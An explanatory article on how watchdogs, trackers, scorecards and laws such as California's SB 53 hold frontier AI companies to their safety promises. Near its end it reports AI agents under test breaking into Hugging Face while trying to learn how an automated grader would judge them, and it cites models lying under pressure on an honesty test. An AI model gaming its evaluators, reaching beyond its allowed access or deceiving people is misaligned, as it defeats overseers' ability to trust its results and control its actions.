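# Watchdogs, petitions and whistleblowers: how outsiders and insiders hold frontier AI companies to account

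## Who monitors AI companies from outside, and what do they watch?

A few small nonprofit groups, along with volunteers and some former employees, monitor frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. They read what the companies publish, compare it with the companies' earlier promises, and publicise the differences. These groups are watchdogs, meaning that they work independently of the companies and have no legal authority over them.

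For several years, most of the rules on the gravest risks of frontier AI models came from the companies' own promises. Since January 2026, California law has given some of those promises legal force, so outsiders who spot a broken promise may now also have found a violation of the law.

### What the companies have promised

Watchdogs work largely from two documents that the companies write. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, covering which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In principle, anyone can compare the two to see whether the company did what it said it would.

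METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development.

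Each company decides for itself what is sufficient. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in only eight. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In July 2026, a review panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

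The promise that watchdogs cite most often is the Seoul commitments, a set of pledges by AI companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and four more joined later. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog then about a year old, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. METR's count from the end of 2025 also suggests that some signatories had not published a framework, since twelve companies had one and twenty had signed.

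### How some promises became law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, and then convened a working group to design a policy, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. He approved SB 1047's successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, though nearly everyone still calls it SB 53.

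Under the Act, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is the duty that matters most to watchdogs. They must review the framework every year and, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, publish any material change within 30 days with a short reason. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, though these reports overlap heavily with what companies were already putting in system cards. Developers must report critical safety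 incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Kodama and Chen (2026) write in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding. Even for the smallest firm that the Act treats as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

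Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and also oversees charities. The Act lets certain employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but it doesn't let outsiders sue. A watchdog that believes it has found a breach can publish the evidence or send it to the attorney general, who decides whether to sue.

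The law also leaves most of the content of the rules to the companies. It prescribes the topics that a framework must cover, including the company's security practices and its use of third parties, and the dangers that the company must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; serious crimes that an AI system commits by itself; and systems that escape their developers' control. But the company decides where a threshold lies and whether a given model has crossed it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," which slightly overstates the companies' freedom. The Midas Project's own magazine, Model Republic, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own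 safety commitments* that legislators left both the substance of the rules and the checking to the companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Kodama and Chen point out two differences: the New York act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to include more detail in their frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on any company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it; Meta declined and must show compliance by other means. Signatories must assess much the same dangers as in California, plus harmful manipulation, and set measurable risk tiers for each. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office within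 two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models, which Kodama and Chen do not list among the duties under SB 53. The companies have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission is set to begin enforcement a year later.

### The groups that do the watching

A tracker is a public, regularly updated record of what companies promised and what they did. The Midas Project runs the trackers that come up most in this field. Its Seoul Tracker follows the 2024 commitments, and its Watchtower dashboard logs changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. In September 2026, the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without risk ratings that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance.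 The Midas Project has no inside access. Its advertisement for a researcher, *Research Specialist*, lists its sources as corporate disclosures, court and regulatory filings, press reports and insiders' accounts.

The Midas Project is tiny. Johnston, who came from animal-welfare campaigning, founded it in early 2024. According to a funding appeal from late that year, he was its only full-time employee, it had spent less than $25,000 since the summer, and its platform for online activism had about 60 users. In autumn 2025, The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* still described him as founder and sole employee. The group was by then trying to expand, and as well as the researcher post it advertised full-time jobs in *Program Manager* and *Communications Lead*, all with a deadline of 15 November 2025. In March 2026 its home page, *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*, said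 that most people taking part in its campaigns were unpaid volunteers.

More than 10,000 people signed an open letter that The Midas Project organised in 2025, asking OpenAI to explain its plans to restructure. It was a joint letter whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former OpenAI staff, so the count reflects the reach of that alliance more than The Midas Project's own following. A supporter's fundraising page on the site where the group collects donations may be a better guide to its following. In November 2026 the page showed $490 from five people, raised for two organisations.

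Other groups publish scorecards, which grade companies against chosen criteria. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In July 2026 its highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, Axios reported. The institute's work is much broader than the Midas Project's and includes grantmaking, educational outreach, and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in EU institutions, according to its podcast's page. But grading companies doesn't require a large organisation. AI Lab Watch, which rated them on their safety practices, was the project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman.

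A scorecard can also test one company against one agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, from autumn 2026, grades OpenAI on the restructuring it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The deal turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in control. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because almost the same people sit on both boards.

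Coalitions spend less time collecting evidence and more time pressuring people with power. The Tech Oversight Project's letter *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) is typical. In April 2026, the group and 13 others working on AI safety, disability rights and children's online safety urged Democratic members of Congress to reject the endorsement of Leading the Future, a political fund that the coalition said supported overriding existing state AI laws. Supporters have also been asked to press attorneys general. Johnston asked his to write to them while OpenAI's restructuring was still under review. He had found almost no past examples of the public doing so, and thought a stack of polite letters might have some influence for that reason. He expected the letters to affect the deal's terms, but not to stop it.

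The groups described so far depend on what companies disclose or what leaks out. Whistleblowers supply information those groups would not otherwise get. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who tells managers, the authorities or the public about wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. The risks they face include retaliation (punishment such as dismissal or loss of pay) and legal trouble under a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise a company.

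The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs an anonymous reporting system, points insiders to sources of help and publishes advice on operational security. Two former startup founders, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, set it up in early 2024 under the name OAISIS, and an older German nonprofit, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, hosts it. In June 2026, the initiative's *About AIWI* page listed ten people, three of them volunteers.

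In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) also led a coalition asking companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its policy, and it did so only after revelations about its non-disparagement terms. The group later made 13 recommendations to OpenAI. Its site quotes a January 2026 report in The Information that a new version of OpenAI's policy fully or partly addressed eight of them.

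### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators test a company's models with its cooperation, and outside auditors examine its practices as well as its models. Neither is a watchdog in the sense used here, because both need the company to give them access.

Under the EU Code's guidance, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, evaluators' access can extend to a model's internal computations and to versions with most of the safeguards removed. The guidance recommends at least twenty business days for testing before release. Evaluators can rerun a test to see whether a published result is right, on terms that the company has helped to set. A tracker such as The Midas Project has no such access. It can point out that a test result is missing from a system card, but it cannot rerun the test to check a published result.

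Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, wants such access to become routine. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI, to promote outside audits and work on standards for them, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. At the launch, he and more than 30 researchers and governance experts published a paper that sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be solid enough to support treaties.

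AVERI also shows how different funding is in this neighbouring field. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. The $7.5 million is about 300 times what The Midas Project spent in its first half-year.

### A first campaign: Cognition, June 2024

On 13 June 2024, in *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) named Cognition as the group's first major target. Cognition was a startup less than a year old, valued at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, was an AI agent that could browse the web and write and run code on its own. Johnston could find no published safety policy, and the company had not answered his emails.

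The Midas Project demanded that Cognition publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, as most leading AI companies had done or said they would do. It posted a petition, asked supporters to spread the campaign on social media, and offered volunteers tasks such as emailing and phoning specific stakeholders. Johnston modeled the campaign on those against battery cages, in which animal-welfare groups threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations. Nearly all large American food companies eventually promised to change. He chose Cognition because he thought its product was risky and its safety record poor, and because the company was too small to ignore a campaign.

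Readers of the announcement on a forum about effective charity questioned the choice of Cognition. One pointed out that the company seemed to build on other companies' models instead of training its own, so the larger dangers lay elsewhere. Johnston largely agreed, but answered that a new group could not yet take on the largest companies. Another reader argued that Cognition sold to businesses, which care less about public shame than consumer brands do, and that employees, investors and regulators would be better pressure points. Johnston replied that animal campaigners had won hundreds of commitments from food manufacturers and distributors, some of which sell only to other businesses. The reader conceded the point. It is unclear whether an approach that worked in campaigns about eggs would also work on software companies, and this campaign offers little evidence that it would.

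Cognition did publish an *Acceptable Use Policy*, whose January 2026 version sets rules for customers who use Devin and the company's other products, and reserves the right to monitor them. The policy does not cover how Cognition would test its own product for danger, which is what the campaign had asked. The only evidence linking the policy to the campaign is Johnston's statement, and software companies routinely publish such policies.

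In his appeal to donors a few months later, Johnston wrote that The Midas Project had no strong record of getting companies to change how they assess risk. He said this was because companies take a threat to their reputation seriously only once a campaign reaches a critical mass, which his had not. He added that the group would consider closing down or turning to something else if clear signs of impact did not appear at some point.

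## How does a tracker show that a company broke its own safety policy?

A tracker shows a breach by comparing the exact wording of a policy with a new model's system card and release date. The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower, and its magazine, Model Republic, has written up the dashboard's main cases, which involve xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The magazine is an interested party. The companies' own documents support most of its reporting but also contain exceptions and qualifications that it leaves out.

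### How the comparison works

A tracker first saves a dated copy of every policy and system card, so that it can prove later edits, which companies sometimes make without notice. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch caught one such edit, which he describes in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). The first version of xAI's card for its Grok 4 model named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of the model's hacking ability. On 21 or 22 August 2025, xAI removed the name but left the card's date at 20 August. The card still cited third-party tests as evidence that Grok 4 was a weaker hacker than a human professional. Stein-Perlman didn't know why xAI had made the change.

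The tracker compares each new version of a policy with its saved copy of the last one. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included sample score limits for tests of dangerous capabilities. xAI had removed them by August, and Stein-Perlman noted that Grok 4 scored well above the draft's limits for hacking.

The tracker then looks for promises that an outsider could test. A promise to keep a model below a certain score on a named public test is easy to check if the company publishes the score. xAI's statement that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information is much harder to check, because outsiders can't inspect its systems.

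When a company releases a new model, the tracker compares its system card with the version of the policy in force on the release date. Sometimes the tracker finds no card. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without one. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but there was still no card a week later.

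A careful tracker also asks the company for comment before publishing. The reply may correct a mistake, and it records the company's version of events, which later documents may contradict. The entry should link to the documents so that readers can repeat the comparison.

### xAI and the honesty test

The clearest case involves a test called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that rewards a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a prospective visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the visitor yes but answers no in the neutral version, the testers count a lie.

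In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deploying a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK." A model could meet this condition while giving very few honest answers because, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, answers that are not lies include refusals and evasions. The older Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%.

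Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model that writes software. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over its limit. It had used the same evaluation for Grok 4, so the figure does not come from an unusual test set-up.

xAI explained the result in the card itself. It said that the score might partly reflect safety training, which taught the model to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It added that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "pose serious concerns". It made no mention of its limit. Model Republic summarises this as a claim that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, which goes a little further than what xAI wrote.

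The explanation is a weak defence. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI had made no exception for particular uses or for less capable models. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat. Model Republic adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on a computer than with one used only for chat.

xAI had a better defence available. Near the end of its framework, the company described it as "conceivable" that the benefits of some releases would be greater than the risks that a given test had revealed. Neither Model Republic nor Stein-Perlman discusses this sentence. But xAI did not invoke it or weigh any benefits in the card, and its example was a release to trusted parties who would use a model for cyber defence. It offered Grok Code Fast 1 to ordinary users through partner companies. On the documents, xAI broke its rule.

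The press reported the breach about a month later, in the week California's governor signed SB 53. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) credited AI Lab Watch with spotting it. Stein-Perlman told the outlet that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is partly fair, because xAI published the score but never told readers that it exceeded the company's limit. Without the published score, nobody outside the company could have proved the breach. The breach had no consequences under SB 53, which was not yet in force.

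xAI had also promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries". The card gives an answer rate of 17% on a test called AgentHarm, which a tracker could easily mistake for a second breach. The promise concerned biology and chemistry questions from xAI's internal test set, while AgentHarm measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks of many kinds. Stein-Perlman correctly made a narrower complaint, that xAI had not reported whether it met the one-in-20 limit.

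Trackers make mistakes too. Model Republic reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The figure is almost certainly a *dishonesty* rate, because xAI's limit applied to dishonesty.

Stein-Perlman considers the limit nearly meaningless for safety, because MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to, and a model with hidden aims could behave honestly throughout the test. The 71.9% result is therefore good evidence of how seriously xAI took its own rule in August 2025, but it doesn't help much in judging how dangerous the company's coding model was.

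### Google and the Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the safety tests of that earlier model. The dispute was over whether those tests still covered Deep Think.

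Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company would reassess later versions of a model if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. According to Model Republic, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

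A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think. An outside commentary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, also concluded that the updated Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Model Republic infers that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

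That inference looks sound, and Google's first answer was at best misleading. Google could reply that the new model builds on Gemini 3 Pro, as it says in the card. Whether Google broke its framework is less clear than Model Republic suggests.

One reason is that the framework contains an exception. Google DeepMind wrote that the steps of an assessment need not be repeated "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". This is partly reasonable, because Google sets its alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so a model that stays below the threshold should remain safe until the next round of tests. That safety margin was thinner for cyberattacks, where Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold.

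Google had also never promised to publish each assessment. The framework's disclosure section covers models that pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and even for those, Google only "aims" to share information with governments. Google therefore did not breach the framework by not publishing a report in the week after 12 February.

The remaining question is when Google did the testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which found that the model had reached none of the dangerous capability levels. But it scored 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

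But the card dates these results only to February 2026. If Google finished the evaluation before 12 February, it followed its rule and then described the situation badly to The Midas Project. If it finished later, it may have released a much stronger model based on an old assessment. Google could resolve this by saying which day it finished the evaluation.

### Anthropic, and rules that change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In December 2025, METR still listed the policy among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

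Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page calls this its compliance framework for SB 53, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it. Model Republic calls the compliance framework much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to safeguards, how it protects its models from theft and how it responds to incidents, but the complaint is that little of this binds the company.

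On 24 February 2026, Anthropic put version 3.0 of its voluntary policy into effect without the old promise to pause. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a secondary account, describes a narrower replacement that applies only if Anthropic's leadership judges that two conditions are both true at once. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

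Model Republic quotes two people at Anthropic explaining the decision. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but his account implies that the strictest promise in the industry gave the company a reason to test itself less honestly. Two outside writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

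None of this was a breach. To prove a breach, a tracker must show that the policy in force on a given day forbade what the company did that day. A tracker can show that a company changed a rule by comparing two versions of the policy, but it must then persuade readers that the new version is worse, and the company may have a reasonable case that it isn't.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its framework, but it only has to publish a reason for weakening it. Anthropic had named a different document as its SB 53 framework, so it probably didn't even have to publish a reason for dropping the pause from its voluntary policy.

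Some policy changes are easy to miss. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google promised to reassess a model after a material increase in performance, explaining that such an increase might undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, two months after the Deep Think dispute, turns this explanation into a second condition. Google now has to reassess the model only if it also believes the increase could undermine those reasons. Under the new wording, a jump in performance like Deep Think's would not by itself require a full reassessment.

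The company's list of changes describes this part of the revision only as "more detail on our risk management process". Under a new glossary, versions of a model also count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which would help Google in any repeat of the dispute. Other changes made the framework stricter. Google added a tier of lower-level risks to track and raised the security it recommends for several dangerous capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomed what it called a clearer five-step process.

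xAI took longer to remove the rule that it had broken. It kept the 50% limit in the version that xAI (2025) wrote on 30 December to comply with SB 53, so for the first half of 2026 a model with a score like Grok Code Fast 1's could have exposed it to a fine. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has no MASK limit and no limit on restricted queries. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". The new text borrows heavily from the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have rewritten it for European regulators and not to escape an awkward number. Either way, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time would no longer break any stated limit.

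### What public documents cannot show

A tracker can only compare what a company has chosen to publish. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had disclosed no safety testing for that model or earlier ones. xAI had no system card and still had only a draft framework. A month later it published both a framework and a card, and within days it had committed a provable breach, so it looked worse after becoming more transparent.

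Counting violations can make companies that make specific promises look worse than those that make vague ones or none. METR noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied on numerical tests much more heavily than most companies did, and outsiders can easily see when a company fails such a test. Anthropic made news when it dropped its promise to pause, which could not happen to a company that had never made one. If trackers report only broken and weakened promises, the safest course for a company is to promise little, and vaguely. Trackers can reduce this problem by also recording which companies have no rule on a subject and stating how strong a policy remains after a change.

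Vague wording also protects companies more directly. Google can argue over what "material" and "still appropriate" mean, and xAI over what was "conceivable". OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous" when critics accused it of skipping required safeguards for a coding model in February 2026. Each company interprets the policy it wrote, and Model Republic points out that no independent body can settle the argument before the model ships.

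A tracker also can't tell from a system card whether the tests were any good, or whether the public model behaves like the one in the card. Outsiders can sometimes check this by trying the product. After xAI reported that Grok 4 refused nearly all harmful requests, Stein-Perlman asked it how to make a nerve agent, and it complied, though it no longer did by the time he published. One person's prompts are weak evidence, but researchers can test models systematically. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. The system detected changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced.

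Neither approach shows what happens inside a company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers investigate on its premises for METR. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days there over three visits, took no payment and wrote more than 90 pages. They concluded that the break-in was a small part of a much larger effort by the agents to work out how an automated grader would judge them. A tracker could not have learned this by comparing a framework with a system card.

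As conditions of that access, the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI could redact their report. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders who work from public documents know far less, but they don't need the company's permission to publish.

### Who should write the rules, and who should check them?

The usual remedy is independent auditing. Google should have records of when it tested Deep Think, and xAI should have records of how often its coding model answered restricted queries. An auditor with access to those records could probably have settled both questions quickly. Without an auditor, outsiders have to rely on company spokespeople. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts, found that outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks was still limited.

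Model Republic supports audits but argues that they would not be enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because in the magazine's view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to follow. An audit also would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Somebody other than the company would have to set a minimum standard.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees SB 53's lack of such standards as arguably a strength. He thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best rules, and that technologists should take the lead.

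xAI's honesty test offers him some support. Suppose that California had written a 50% limit on MASK into law in 2025. Every large developer would then have had to pass a test that a close observer of the industry thought almost worthless, and companies would have trained their models to do well on it, which would have made it less informative still. Stein-Perlman went further and argued that no existing benchmark could give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues dangerous goals of its own. If he was right, legislators had no good test to prescribe.

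But xAI chose that test itself, so leaving the choice to technologists did not produce a good test either. Model Republic concedes that Ball is probably right about legislators. It proposes a third party instead, as in American accounting. The nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that public companies must follow, so a company can't redefine revenue after a bad quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board.

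The magazine also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. A private regulator that competes for clients may be tempted to go easy on them, so the plan would depend heavily on how strictly the government policed the licences.

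The accounting comparison is imperfect because accountants broadly agree on how to measure revenue, while AI researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is safe. A standards body for AI would probably have to start with simpler requirements. It could make companies date their evaluations, report every result next to the limit it relates to, and list each policy change in plain words. These rules would have resolved most of the remaining uncertainty about xAI and Google without requiring agreement on which tests are best.

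Nobody has yet created such a body. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks on them.

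## How are company scorecards made, and what do the grades mean?

Scorecards are meant to show whether a company is more careful than its competitors. A tracker can show that a company broke one of its own rules, but it can't make that comparison. Scorecard makers choose indicators, which are the practices they will look for. They gather evidence from public documents or questionnaires, have reviewers score it, and combine the scores using weights, which set how much each indicator counts. Two careful teams can make different choices at each step and rank the same companies differently.

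### Scoring promises with a checklist

The simplest scorecards use only yes-or-no questions. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and research into social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

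Many of the commitments were too loose to mark as kept or broken. One covered empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The researchers split that one into four yes-or-no questions, and all eight commitments into 30 questions, keeping the original wording. They took their method from an earlier Stanford scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company scored 1 on a question if they found enough evidence in its own documents, published by the end of 2024, and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

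OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them could copy the model.

That 17% shows the main weakness of grading from public documents. The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to tell the public how. A company with excellent security that kept quiet about it scored the same zero as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that companies could usually publish more without harming themselves, and that using only companies' own disclosures is fairer because each company then controls its score. That makes the comparison between companies fair, but the 17%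 is still best read as a measure of how little they have disclosed rather than how secure they are.

The researchers also concede that the commitment on weights was a poor fit for several signatories that mostly don't develop models. They recommend that governments write future commitments for particular kinds of company and require each company to report what it did.

### How weights decide the order

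SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, uses a finer scale. Its researchers grade only safety frameworks, not system cards or research papers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0% for something the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating (reducing) them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

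SaferAI's weights are nested. In its scores from July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks described in the literature and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. Those two criteria counted equally, so Anthropic got 30% for classifying known risks. That item made up 40% of risk identification, which made up 25% of the total, so it added three percentage points to Anthropic's overall score.

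A company's grade can depend heavily on how the scorecard weights its indicators. Suppose a scorecard has two indicators, testing and disclosure, and grades two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch.

| Invented company | Testing | Disclosure | Total with equal weights | Total with testing at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| Birch | 50 | 90 | 70 | 62 |

Birch wins with equal weights, and Alder wins once testing counts for more than 62.5%. Nobody has changed any evidence or any score.

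The same thing can happen with SaferAI's real scores. Meta beats Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three parts shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would win by 21.6% to 21%. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% and would lose first place if governance counted for 15%. SaferAI's weights are its own judgment of what matters most, so a one-point gap means little. The larger gaps are more reliable. Cohere, in last place with 8%, scored below both Anthropic and OpenAI in every part, so no choice of weights would put it ahead of either.

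The median score was 18%, partly because of the standard used. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. Between them, AI companies therefore already promise much of what SaferAI asks for.

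SaferAI gives firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". This partly offsets the advantage that trackers give to vague promises. But SaferAI's researchers assume that each company will follow its framework. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty within a week of publishing its framework, yet it still scored 22% on risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind. The researchers also check only that a process exists, so a company could set a danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

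They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score at least means that the framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for bias.

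SaferAI has changed its method. Its first ratings, introduced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, were out of five and drew on all of a company's public documents, so they can't be compared directly with the later percentages. SaferAI still maintains the ratings and updated them in July 2026. The scores in the paper predate that update, and Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause.

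### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of its scorecard, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

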